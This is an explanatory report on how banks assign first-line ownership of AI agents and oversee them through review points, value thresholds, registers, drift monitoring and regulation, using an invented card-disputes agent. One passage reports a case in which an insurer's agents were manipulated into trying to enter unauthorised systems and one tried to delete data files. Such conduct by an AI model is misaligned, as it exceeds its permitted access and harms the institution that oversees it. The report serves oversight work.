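# First-line ownership of agentic AI in banks: human review points, approval thresholds and runtime constraints

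## AI agents in banks and the three lines of defence

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans a series of steps and uses tools to carry out a task. In a bank, those tools can reach the ledger, the payment system and the customer file, so the task may end in an action such as issuing a refund, making a payment or closing a fraud alert. The business unit that uses the agent, such as a card-disputes team, bears the risk of what it does. Banks have long divided this kind of responsibility among three lines of defence, and they use ordinary checks to stop mistakes or find them later. They designed both the scheme and the checks for clerks and conventional software. Agents fit the scheme only in part, and how well they fit depends largely on what they may do without a person's approval.

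### From a score to an action

Suppose a customer disputes a card payment. A scoring model takes the amount, merchant and location and returns a number, such as a 0.87 probability of fraud. Nothing happens to the account until a rule or a person acts on that number. A chatbot can tell the customer how to make a claim or draft a letter for a member of staff. Its text may be wrong, and a customer who relies on it may lose money, but the chatbot does not change any records. An agent is given a goal, such as settling the claim. It looks up the payment, fetches the merchant's proof of delivery, checks the case against the dispute rules, decides whether to give a refund, posts it if so, and writes to the customer. If the proof of delivery is missing, the agent looks for other evidence, even though nobody specified that step in advance.

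*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes the same cycle in general terms: the system breaks an objective into sub-tasks, picks and calls tools, observes the results and revises its approach. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses a narrower definition. Its consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), counts as agents only autonomous systems that plan, reason and execute complex goals independently. Under that definition, a system that pauses for approval before each refund might not qualify, though many banks would call it an agent.

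The software now covers more of the work. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) sorts financial AI into three generations (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic), distinguished more by how much they automate than by how sophisticated the model is. Gong argues that the stability of whole markets depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions connect and govern them. Similarly, within a single bank, a language model that is allowed to post refunds poses a different risk from the same model when it can only draft them, and testing the model alone will not show the difference.

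### What banks use agents for in late 2026

There is no reliable figure for AI adoption in banks. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of adoption sceptically because the industry has no clear definition to measure them against. Headline survey figures range from 30% to 80%, mostly because the surveys asked different respondents and counted different things.

The 80% figure comes from a UK survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England ran jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. *AI In Financial Services* (The Legal 500, 2026) explains that 196 firms responded, but the detailed findings, including the one on agents, are based on the 105 that gave full responses. Eighty per cent of 105 is 84 firms, or 43% of all respondents. Participation was voluntary (Whittaker, *Keeping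 an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), and the survey covered financial services as a whole, not just banks.

Most AI agents in the survey recommend an action and leave the decision and its execution to a person, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even when planned deployments are included.

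The Cambridge survey, which gathered answers from 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026, is the best source on the split between pilots and production. Its headline figure of 52% in "active adoption" of agentic AI combines the 29% that were piloting agents with the 23% that had gone further. Among traditional institutions, which include insurers and others as well as banks, 24% were piloting and 23% had deployed. These figures are nearly a year old, and they are weak evidence about large banks in particular because respondents graded their own maturity and 37% of the firms had fewer than 50 employees.

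A newer survey, by Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, covered 20 large financial groups and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01 reports in *代理型AI席捲金融業* that 30% used agentic AI in their operations and another 25% were piloting it. The percentages in that report are all multiples of five, which suggests they are shares of the 20 groups, so 30% would be six groups.

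The Boston Consulting Group examined 26 systemically important banks and found that at 88% of them agents made up no more than a tenth of all AI applications, as Börsianer reports in *Banken* (2026). A bank can therefore count as an adopter even if agents are only a small share of its AI. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 41% of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries said that their organisations used agentic AI. That figure does not separate pilots from production, and SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, took part in the research.

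On the uses themselves the sources agree fairly well. TechCentral (2026) lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. Lewis Silkin adds coding assistance and internal productivity, and the Hong Kong groups also reported document retrieval, drafting and some trading-related activity. India shows a similar boundary for AI in general. Shinde (2026), in *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale*, describes a survey of 40 executives by the banking technology firm Zeta, in which use clustered in low-stakes tasks that a person can review and dropped off sharply for end-to-end workflows and high-consequence decisions. Cost is another brake. McKinsey told Reuters that spending on the computation behind agents could reach 20% of total labour costs, and that banks had become choosier about where to deploy them, as CNA reports in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey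 says*. (McKinsey also found that most banks block outside agents, the kind that a customer might send, from authorising transactions. The agents at issue here are the bank's own.)

Perhaps a quarter to a third of established institutions run agents in live operations, and the UK share is probably higher if advisory agents are included. Very few let an agent move money on its own, so an agent that posts refunds is ahead of common practice, and there is little direct evidence on how to control one.

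### Who answers for the agent

The three lines of defence divide responsibility for risk inside a bank. The first line is the business units that run an activity, take its risk and operate its daily controls. The second line, the independent risk and compliance functions, sets standards and challenges the first line. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two. The arrangement is meant to draw on the business units' knowledge of where the work goes wrong without making them the sole judges of whether it is safe, since they also have targets to meet.

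It can be unclear who the first line is for an AI agent. A vendor trains the language model, the bank's technology department connects it to internal systems, the second line may have approved it, and a business unit uses it. If a refund goes wrong, each can blame another. The industry does not agree on who should be responsible for AI either. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked, 38% of regulators placed responsibility primarily on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of firms. The most common answer among firms, at 35%, was to decide case by case. Under first-line ownership, the bank decides before anything goes wrong that the unit using the agent is accountable for it, through one named owner.

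The second line carries out part of its challenge through model risk management, the bank's process for listing, validating, monitoring and approving models. This process is well established for credit scores. Validators who did not build the model test it on past cases, approve it for a stated use and watch whether its accuracy drifts. The same inputs give the same score each time, so test results stay informative. An agent may take different steps to handle two similar claims, and small errors accumulate across those steps. If a task takes six steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task correctly about 94% of the time (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941). Validators therefore have to examine the full sequence of steps and tool calls, called the trajectory, as well as the final answer. They also have to know that the agent exists. In the survey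 that IT-Online describes, 92% of respondents reported at least one large language model that someone had built or was running outside formal governance.

### Checks before and checks after

Banks have long used the maker-checker rule for work that moves money. One person proposes a transaction and another approves it, and the payment system prevents the same user from doing both. An agent can easily act as the maker, with a member of staff as the checker. But the rule's value depends on the second judgement being independent, which is harder to maintain. A checker who reads only the agent's summary of a claim is judging the summary rather than the claim itself. Using a second agent as the checker helps less than it seems to if both run on the same language model, because they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

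Preventive controls act before a transaction takes effect. Maker-checker is one, and so is a cap in the refund software that rejects anything over a set amount. Detective controls find errors afterwards, as when a supervisor samples last month's closed claims. For agents, the corresponding terms are embedded control, which sits inside the workflow and acts before or during the action, and ex-post review, which looks at actions that have already taken effect. The bank pays for an embedded check on every action it covers, including the great majority that were right. Ex-post review is cheaper because it can work from a sample, but its value depends on reversibility, meaning how completely, quickly and cheaply the bank can undo the action. The bank can usually recover a refund credited to its own customer, but it may not be able to recover a payment to an account elsewhere that the recipient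 empties within the hour.

Human review can either prevent harm or detect it afterwards. With a human in the loop, the agent stops at each decision until a person approves, changes or refuses its proposal. With a human on the loop, the agent carries on while a person watches and can step in. The second arrangement is often a detective control, because it prevents harm only if the person can notice a problem and act before the transaction takes effect. If a refund posts in two seconds, the person will only be able to catch a mistake afterwards, even with a stop button.

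In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, wants people to check AI results at numerous points along a process and not just at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepts a high degree of automation in customer identity checks and fraud detection, provided that banks keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". Neither position specifies how many checks are enough. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that manual review of AI-written code is becoming increasingly ineffective because so much is produced so quickly.

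### A card-disputes agent

The trade-offs are easier to see with numbers. The agent used for them from here on is an invention, and so are its figures. It works for the card-disputes team of a retail bank, settles customers' claims and posts the refunds. It handles 10,000 claims a month, and 2% of the refunds it proposes are wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, every claim leads to one proposed refund, the error rate is the same for small and large claims, and a wrong refund is wrong by its full amount. (A real bank would also have to count the valid claims that its agent turned down.) Without any control, a month looks like this:

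| | Claims up to £300 | Claims over £300 | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Average refund | £40 | £1,000 | £136 |
| Total refunds | £360,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,360,000 |
| Wrong refunds | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Money wrongly refunded | £7,200 | £20,000 | £27,200 |

Small claims account for nine in ten errors, but large claims account for nearly three-quarters of the misspent money. A control meant to reduce the number of errors would therefore focus on small claims, while one meant to reduce losses would focus on large ones. Having a person review every claim would cover both, but it would require about one decision a minute over a month of 21 eight-hour working days, and 98 out of every 100 proposals would be correct.

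The averages are also based on a steady 2% error rate, so they leave out the worst case, in which the software fails all at once, for example after an update that makes it misread every claim. One working day of entirely wrong refunds would cost about £65,000, more than twice the losses of a normal month. The damage a fault can do before someone stops it is called its blast radius. A daily ceiling on total refunds would limit that damage, which reviewing a sample of last month's claims cannot do, but it would not stop the ordinary 2% of errors. The disputes team and its second line have to decide which controls to build into the agent's work, who runs them, and what they can safely leave to later review.

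## What a business unit does when it owns an agent

For the invented card-disputes agent, the natural owner is the manager who runs the disputes team. The owner decides what the agent is for, asks for the powers it needs, shows that its controls work and stops it when they fail, but does not have to write the software. The second line questions those decisions and can delay some of them. The boundary between the first and second lines is not fully settled, and two schemes published in 2026 draw it in different places.

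### Two published divisions of work

IBM Promontory's February 2026 white paper, *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, sets out the broader scheme. IBM sells services of this kind, and the paper presents two use cases without naming an institution or reporting measurements. It argues that banks can govern agents without a separate system if they apply model risk management more strictly and continuously, and join it to operational risk management, which deals with losses from failed processes, people and systems.

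Under this scheme, the business unit owns the agent, including its operation, the use of its decisions and the results. The agent's tier determines how many human review points, approval thresholds and runtime constraints the unit must build into its process. The unit also runs the monitoring tools and is responsible for stopping the agent. The second line designs the tiering method, challenges the unit's controls and sets the levels at which the unit must escalate a problem.

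In this approach, the unit that uses an agent owns it, wherever that unit sits in the organisation chart. In one use case, an insurer's risk department uses an agent to draft capital scenarios, so it is the first line for that agent. IBM Promontory still wants a second line to set standards and challenge the results, but it does not say which unit would do this when the risk department, the usual challenger, is the user.

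Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, propose that banks approve capabilities rather than whole agents or individual tools. A capability is a bounded set of actions, together with the tools it may use, the constraints on it and the evidence that validators need. The disputes agent might have four: finding the merchant's evidence, applying the dispute rules, calculating the refund and posting it. Szpruch and colleagues argue that a bank with dozens of agents cannot practically validate each one from scratch. If it approves individual tools, it has to start again whenever it replaces one, and it misses the risks that come from how an agent uses them.

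The second line keeps a catalogue of approved capabilities, each with an evidence pack of known failures, tests, thresholds and monitoring signals. The business unit combines capabilities into a use case and answers for the result. Security and operations staff control the tools an agent can reach and protect the logs.

When an owner proposes a new use, reviewers check whether the catalogue covers its capabilities and the way it combines them, which tier applies, and what controls that tier requires. They also check whether the new use needs stronger controls than earlier uses had, and whether the logs will be good enough to enforce the rules and reconstruct an incident. The new use inherits earlier approvals unless it brings more autonomy, wider authority, greater impact, more exposure or errors that are harder to undo. Suppose the bank's complaints team already uses the evidence-finding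 capability to draft letters. The disputes agent can inherit the tests of whether that capability finds the right document. But the agent also posts money, and if posting is new to the catalogue, that capability needs its own full evaluation.

Szpruch and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a credit memo but do not report a trial in a bank. Staff from HSBC, US Bank, Commerzbank and several other banks commented on drafts, which suggests that those banks are familiar with the problem but does not show that they work this way. Szpruch and colleagues concede that testing capabilities separately can miss interactions between them. They also warn that without reliable logs and change control, claims of reuse may hide work that has moved elsewhere.

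### From purpose to retirement

The seven steps in that scheme end with change control, but the Financial Stability Board's June draft includes retirement as the last stage of an agent's life. The table below combines the three documents and applies them to the disputes agent. A few of the second line's powers, such as refusing an incomplete register entry or questioning a retirement, are inferences from its general duties.

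| Step | What the owner produces | What the second line may do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A statement of permitted and prohibited uses | Reject a purpose that is too broad to test or exceeds the bank's risk appetite |
| Register | An entry with the version, tools, dependencies and responsible staff | Refuse an incomplete entry |
| Permissions | A request for each system and action the agent needs | Challenge powers that the purpose does not require (security staff can refuse access) |
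| Tier | A proposed tier, with reasons | Require a higher tier |
| Controls | Working controls and test results | Demand more tests or withhold approval |
| Remaining risk | A signed estimate of the losses that the controls will not stop | Refuse a risk above the bank's limit |
| Monitoring | Regular results against agreed thresholds | Tighten the thresholds or order revalidation |
| Incidents | Containment, a record of the cause and redress for customers | Require changes to the controls |
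| Changes | A description of the change and new test results | Withhold approval |
| Retirement | Proof that access has ended and the records are safe | Challenge missing records or unfinished claims |

The later steps depend on a precise purpose. "Handle card disputes" would permit almost anything. The disputes team could instead write that the agent settles retail customers' claims, refunds no more than the disputed amount and pays only the account that made the payment. The team might also prohibit the agent from handling claims on business accounts, changing a customer's address or closing a fraud investigation. Security staff can then withhold the permissions those actions need, and testers can check whether the agent is able to take them. The owner asks for access to the payment record, the proof of delivery, the refund system and the letter templates, but someone else grants it, because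 a person who wants the agent to succeed should not also decide how far into the bank's systems it can reach.

Szpruch and colleagues assign the business unit two levels of testing. The unit first tests each capability against a list of possible failures, such as reading the wrong transaction or accepting an old proof of delivery, and proposes the pass marks. It then tests the assembled agent, including with hostile inputs, to check that the agent cannot take a forbidden step such as posting a large refund without approval. The second line reviews the methods, looks for untested failures and approves the pass marks.

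The Financial Stability Board is stricter about independence, proposing in its draft that testing remain functionally separate from development teams. The disputes agent's developers can still run tests for their own use, but someone else should produce the results that approval depends on. The Board also suggests staged approval, with supervised experiments and a pilot before full deployment. During a pilot, the agent could propose refunds for staff to post.

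The owner should quantify the remaining risk. Even if staff reviewed every refund over £300 and caught every error, which is optimistic, the agent would still misspend £7,200 a month on small refunds, or £86,400 a year. If an update made every small refund wrong, the agent would misspend about £17,000 each working day (£360,000 ÷ 21).

IBM Promontory leaves the business unit accountable for this remaining risk, while the second line compares it with the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk the bank is willing to take. Szpruch and colleagues have the second line approve the remaining risk, effectively giving it a veto. This protects the bank better against an overconfident owner, but it also lets the owner claim later that the risk department had agreed to the loss. The bank can weaken that excuse by recording the owner's decision that the benefit justifies the risk separately from the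 second line's decision that the risk is within the limit.

Once the agent is live, the owner has to monitor how it works as well as how many refunds it gets wrong. An agent may follow every rule but start to take fewer steps, rely on one source or give up less often. Szpruch and colleagues call this orchestration drift. A disputes agent that had stopped opening the merchant's evidence might still approve about the same share of claims, so the monthly totals would look normal. The owner's reports should include how often the agent consulted the evidence and how often it came close to a limit.

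They also distinguish two ways an agent can fail to settle a case. It escalates when it has reached an answer but cannot confirm it with enough confidence, leaving a person with a partial record to check. It abstains when it runs out of permitted steps before reaching an answer, and a person then has to investigate more fully. A rise in escalations may mean that the data or the model has deteriorated, while a rise in abstentions may mean that claims have become more complex or that the step limit is too low.

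When something goes wrong, the disputes team restricts or stops the agent, corrects the affected accounts and records the cause. The second line looks for the same pattern elsewhere in the bank. The failure then becomes a permanent test for every agent that uses the same capability.

Retiring an agent is easy to neglect because its work has already moved elsewhere. The Financial Stability Board mentions lasting risks from data and access, which the bank can address by archiving or disposing of the data. The disputes team would also have to revoke the agent's credentials, hand over open claims, keep the records needed for later complaints, and warn the owners of any agents that use its output.

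### Why the register goes stale

A register is useful as a control only if its entries describe the agents actually running. The Financial Stability Board reports that some large international banks keep one central register in dedicated software, which can track approvals, open issues and links between models. Some banks that use less AI rely on spreadsheets. Banks have added fields for an agent's identifier, components, guardrails and accessible tools.

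Some banks reuse the same agent for several tasks and record its permitted uses and known risks once, under the agent. The more mature of them "certify" an agent for use within set boundaries and note this in the register. This is the best sign that banks keep something like a capability catalogue. The draft does not name these banks or report how well certification works.

An entry can be correct on the day of approval and wrong a week later, even if nobody at the bank has released a new version. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes several ways this happens. The supplier may update the language model on its own schedule, so the agent runs on a model that the bank's validators never tested. Someone may also edit the prompt, the agent's written instructions. For example, a member of the disputes team might add a sentence telling the agent to give customers the benefit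 of the doubt when the proof of delivery is unclear. This creates a new refund policy, even if the employee sees it as a change of wording, and nobody will review it if change control covers only software releases.

The agent may also rely on another agent that has changed. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance, published on 15 October, similarly warns that agents can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts" (quoted in PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026).

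After such a change, the owner needs to know whether the agent has become worse, and a small test may miss the decline. Suppose a supplier's update doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%, and the disputes team reruns the agent on 100 settled claims whose correct outcomes are known. The test has about a 23% chance of producing two errors or fewer, which is no worse than the team would expect from the old version. With 500 claims, the chance of ten errors or fewer falls to about 1%. An owner should therefore set aside several hundred settled claims before launch.

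Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a register that controls whether an agent may run. Software scans each agent's configuration for its model version, tools, prompt and the other agents it relies on. It stores the prompt as a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It also checks the supplier's system for new model versions. An agent can lose its validated status after a new version or a sign of drift, and it cannot run without that status. One agent's failure can also block every agent that depends on it.

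The only test of the idea was a simulation of 17 agents, in which one failure blocked six dependent agents and left ten running. That result follows from the register's design, so it is not evidence that the register would work in a bank. Checking for new versions also helps only if the supplier discloses them. In the same simulation, a drift alarm calibrated by a common method raised warnings on roughly 90% of the highest-tier agents that were behaving normally. The paper's own calibration method fixed this. A bank would need to calibrate its alarms correctly before letting them suspend agents, because suspending a disputes agent would leave staff with about 480 claims to settle by hand each working day.

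The published schemes have broadly similar triggers for fresh approval. Szpruch and colleagues list changes to the model, tools, prompt or memory; wider authority; signs of drift; and incidents. IBM Promontory adds changes in the agent's scope and in how people use it. A change of owner should also trigger fresh approval, because a successor who has not seen the test results cannot answer for the agent.

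They differ more on how much scrutiny each change needs. IBM Promontory wants a formal risk assessment, validation and approval for any modification. Applied literally, that would put a corrected spelling mistake through the same process as new access to the payment system, giving staff a reason not to report small edits. Recording every change and rerunning the stored tests would be more workable. The bank could then require second-line approval only for a new model, wider powers, altered controls or a failed test.

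### Bought and shared agents

The owner of a bought agent may be unable to see its prompt, choose its model version or return to an earlier one. But the owner still decides whether to use the agent, for which claims and with what data, and can have the agent's access cut off. This leaves the bank with considerable control over the disputes agent, and refunds still pass through the bank's own systems, where a cap applies no matter who built the agent.

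The owner depends on the contract for the rest. Where the vendor controls versions, the Financial Stability Board advises banks to require timely information in the contract and to add compensating controls. It also recommends contract terms on audit, data, business continuity and termination.

Vendors' documents are only a partial substitute. A model card describes a model's capabilities and limits but, according to the draft, may not explain how a bank can integrate the model safely. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, shows that an outside auditor has examined the vendor's governance, but the disputes team can't use it to predict how many refunds the agent will get wrong.

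If the vendor does not provide enough information, the bank can test more before launch, limit the agent to low-risk tasks at first or have people supervise it more closely. The draft also mentions warranties and indemnities, which compensate the bank for losses but do not prevent them. If no combination of these measures brings the risk within the bank's appetite, the bank may decide not to use the product.

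A team can also acquire an agent without choosing to. Vendors add AI to services banks already use, and the draft suggests that contracts should allow banks to monitor this. If a routine update enables the bank's disputes software to settle claims by itself, the disputes team becomes the first line for an agent that is not in the register. Some of the ungoverned language models mentioned earlier may have arrived this way.

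When a business unit's agent runs on a platform shared within the bank, colleagues outside the unit hold the control it lacks. The Financial Stability Board describes an unnamed global bank that found the limits of letting each business line develop its own AI. The bank created a central group, reporting to the chief executive, to choose priorities, coordinate deployment and apply common standards. The Board does not specify who answers for results in each business line. Under such an arrangement, ownership could become nominal: the central group might build the agent while a disputes manager signs for tests they have never seen. No published scheme includes a first-hand account from a named bank that would show how often this happens.

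A sensible division would make the platform team answer for the shared model, the logs and the common capabilities, and the disputes team answer for its own agent's purpose, permissions, controls and results. The disputes team would also need notice of platform changes and time to test them, because an update that improves an agent that drafts letters might harm one that posts refunds. Where possible, the disputes team should be able to keep the old version until it finishes testing.

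### Whether the business unit should own the agent

An agent needs a human owner because it cannot be held responsible for its mistakes. In a draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested adapting personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped the idea in the final version and warned that agents do not reason like humans, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

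The argument for choosing an owner in the business unit is that its staff know the work and have the power to change how it is done. Disputes staff, for example, may know that a certain courier marks parcels as delivered when they are still at the depot, and would notice if the agent relied on those records. They also hear from the customers who complain. They can return to manual work the same afternoon, whereas a risk department would first have to persuade them to.

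But the unit does not bear all the harm from a bad agent. Wrong refunds affect its results, but when the agent rejects a valid claim, the customer bears the loss, and damage to the bank's reputation affects every department. An owner with cost targets therefore has a reason to understate the risk, since a lower risk tier means fewer checks and a quicker launch. Narayanan and Nagaraj would have the business owner score the agent's potential impact and the chief risk officer, or a delegate, countersign the score. The countersignature is more useful if the second line has its own information, such as the scores and incident records of similar agents. If it sees only the owner's form, it has the same problem as a checker who reads only the agent's summary of a claim.

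Another objection is that a business manager may lack the technical skill to own an agent. A disputes manager, for example, may be unable to tell whether a prompt change is dangerous or a test is too easy. The Financial Stability Board describes institutions that have trained staff to combine knowledge of their business with AI development skills. A capability catalogue also helps, because each capability comes with its tests, known limits and incident history.

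Szpruch and colleagues warn that an overly prescriptive catalogue could turn the second line into a "de facto design authority". Risk staff would then be judging their own design. To avoid this, the second line can specify the required result, for instance that refunds go only to the account that paid, and let the first line's engineers decide how to achieve it.

The Financial Stability Board's draft advises banks to have live agents monitored by staff who took no part in design and development, so that they are more objective. Both published schemes conflict with this advice, because the business unit that builds the controls also runs the monitoring. CNA lists changes in the final guidance to when agents must seek approval and how closely people should oversee high-risk uses, but none to who should monitor agents.

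The advice is compatible with first-line ownership because it concerns who does the monitoring, not which line they belong to. One group in the disputes team can design the agent and another can monitor it, with the owner accountable for both. This helps because designers tend to explain away faults in their own work, but it does little about shared targets. If both groups report to a manager whose budget depends on the agent, a monitor who wants to stop it has to go against that manager. Another drawback is that someone who did not help to design the agent may not recognise that a shorter trajectory means it has stopped reading the evidence. In a small team, everyone may have helped to design the agent, leaving no separate group to monitor it.

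If an agent only drafts letters, it is probably enough for different people in the unit to own and monitor it. If the agent posts refunds, the monitor also needs thresholds that the owner cannot change, a direct line to the risk department and the authority to stop the agent without the owner's consent. IBM Promontory's scheme meets the first requirement because the second line sets the thresholds. The bank would have to provide the other two through its reporting lines and system permissions. The owner would still be accountable for the results, including the consequences of switching the agent back on.

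## What supervisors expect of the bank and its accountable staff

First-line ownership is an internal arrangement, and supervisors still hold the bank responsible for what its agent does. In some countries, a named executive can also be personally liable. Most texts that discuss agents directly are voluntary, while the binding laws mostly predate agents and apply to them only through general duties.

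| Text | Issuer | Legal force | Application to the card-disputes agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound practices, October 2026 | Financial Stability Board | Voluntary | Direct |
| Model risk guidance, 2026 | US federal banking agencies | Guidance, not law | None, since agents are outside its scope |
| Annual oversight report, 2026 | FINRA | No new duties | None, unless a broker-dealer runs the agent |
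| Senior Managers Regime | UK Parliament and regulators | Law | Through the executive responsible for the area |
| Model risk principles | UK Prudential Regulation Authority | Supervisory expectations | Likely at larger banks |
| Good-practice paper, October 2026 | UK Financial Conduct Authority | Illustrative examples of how to meet existing rules | Direct |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | European Union | Law, with these duties postponed to December 2027 | None, unless the agent also assesses credit |
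| GDPR, Article 22 | European Union | Law | Possible when the agent refuses a claim by itself |
| AI risk management guidelines | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Guidelines, proposed in November 2025 | Direct |

### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) cannot bind banks. Its June draft offered 12 practices as a menu that each bank could adapt to its size and its use of AI, and stated that following them would not release a bank from local law. The final version, published on 15 October, is also voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The law firm Skadden still expects the practices to influence supervision in several countries and advises banks to compare their own governance with them (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

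Under the draft, the board of directors sets the bank's appetite for AI risk and can prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Below the board, the draft builds on the three lines of defence, and banks should record who is responsible at each stage of an agent's life. Banks can choose the owner and can run AI centrally, within business units or through a mixture of the two. Making the disputes manager the owner would fit this advice, but so would several other arrangements.

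The draft is more specific about what an agent may do alone. It says banks should define which actions are prohibited and which need human approval, particularly high-risk actions and steps outside the scope people originally set. For agents that handle money, it suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value. It also suggests giving agents no access to payment systems, so that a person must execute each transaction.

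These suggestions would place very different demands on the disputes team. The team would make about 48 decisions each working day if a person approved only refunds over £300, and about 480 if a person had to execute every refund. Dual authorisation above £300 would require about 48 decisions a day if the bank counts the agent as one of the two authorisers, or about 96 if both must be people. The draft leaves the threshold amount to the bank.

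CNA reports that, in the final version, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and says more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. The intensity of oversight also depends on the agent's autonomy, its complexity and how well people can explain its behaviour, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). None of these press accounts reports that the FSB rejected value thresholds, and a refund's value can be a risk-based trigger.

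But a value threshold can miss some of the harm an agent can do. DIGIT describes a case study in the final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Deleting a file has no transaction value, so a threshold in pounds would not have stopped it. The disputes agent could also refuse a valid £2,000 claim without reaching a £300 threshold, because it would not be paying a refund. Its owner therefore needs triggers based on the type of action and its effect on the customer, as well as the amount.

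The draft also suggests ways to check that human oversight works. A bank can look for rubber-stamping, where a reviewer approves everything without changes. If 2% of the disputes agent's proposals are wrong, the chance that 200 in a row are correct is about 2% (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). A reviewer who has approved 200 consecutive proposals without changes has therefore probably missed an error, although a manager would need to recheck the claims to be sure. A bank can also set triggers for closer oversight. For example, the disputes team might review every refund when the monthly error rate passes 3%, and return to reviewing only large refunds when the rate falls.

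Other suggestions limit the agent itself. Banks should give each agent its own identifier and only the access its task requires, and keep it away from outside systems until they are confident it can use them safely. They should also watch for an agent that starts to read more data than it needs. A disputes agent has to see the contested payment, for instance, but if it starts retrieving the customer's salary history, its owner should find out why.

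The Board's decision to stop comparing agents with "synthetic employees" matters when an owner writes an agent's instructions. A clerk told to clear a backlog of claims quickly would understand that approving all of them was not acceptable, but an agent might not. A clerk's good record is also fairly strong evidence about next month's work, while an agent with a good record may perform differently after its prompt changes. Individual identifiers and restricted access are still useful without the comparison with staff.

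The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and Spain's banking association among the respondents to the consultation. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large financial firms, welcomed the FSB's work in its letter of 21 July but asked for a principles-based approach and objected to any prescriptive use of the practices or their case studies. Its concern is reasonable, because an example from one global bank can turn into an informal requirement if examiners ask every other bank why it does things differently. The FSB kept the practices voluntary but strengthened its advice on agents, citing the feedback, growing interest in the technology and the distinct risks involved.

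### United States: model guidance that excludes agents

In 2026 the US federal banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance that had shaped banks' practice since 2011. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. Validators would still test a conventional fraud score that the disputes agent consults as they did before, because the score is still a model. The guidance does not cover how to test the agent that reads the score and decides what to do next.

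A bank in the United States can still choose to apply the same methods to its agents, for example by using IBM Promontory's scheme, which extends model risk management to agents. The legal change is limited because supervisory guidance in the United States does not have the force of law. In practice, though, banks lose a common benchmark. Two banks may test similar agents in very different ways, and neither can cite the guidance to show that its tests are sufficient.

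The agencies' safety and soundness standards still require a bank to have internal controls suited to its size and activities, including clear lines of authority and responsibility. When a vendor supplies the agent, their 2023 guidance on third parties still applies to due diligence, contracts and monitoring. Neither text specifies when a person must approve an agent's action, so the bank has to justify its own approval rules to examiners.

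Consumer law is more specific. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers including debit-card payments, requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports an error. If the bank finds no error, it must explain its findings in writing and, on request, give the customer the documents it relied on. These duties are the same whether a clerk or an AI agent handles the claim. The disputes agent's records must therefore identify the evidence behind each refusal, and a summary written afterwards would not be enough.

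FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, warns in its 2026 annual oversight report that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority users meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can easily reconstruct what happened. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to monitor agents' access to systems and data, how to track their actions, and which guardrails should restrict them.

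The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing supervision rule requires its members to maintain a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. Separate rules already require automated checks on orders before they reach a market. FINRA does not oversee a bank's disputes team, but a banking group with a brokerage arm may find it easier to use one set of questions for both.

### United Kingdom: the senior manager and the agent's owner

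Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, regulators approve the people who hold a bank's most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. A regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves that the bank broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the area concerned, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An executive might therefore be liable for a long-running fault that they knew about and did nothing to correct, but a wrong refund alone would not be enough.

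The manager of a card-disputes team will usually be too junior to hold one of these roles. The disputes manager then owns the agent and answers for it inside the bank, while a more senior executive, perhaps the head of retail banking or operations, answers to the regulator. The regime does not require an agent to have a first-line owner, but an executive who cannot identify who approved the agent's permissions or who could stop it will find it harder to show that they took reasonable steps.

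This also affects what the owner reports to the executive. Useful information would include the share of large refunds that reviewers changed, the number of valid claims the agent refused and the date of the last test after a model update, whereas a monthly total of settled claims would show little about the risk. The executive does not need to inspect individual refunds, but should be able to show that they asked for this information and acted on it.

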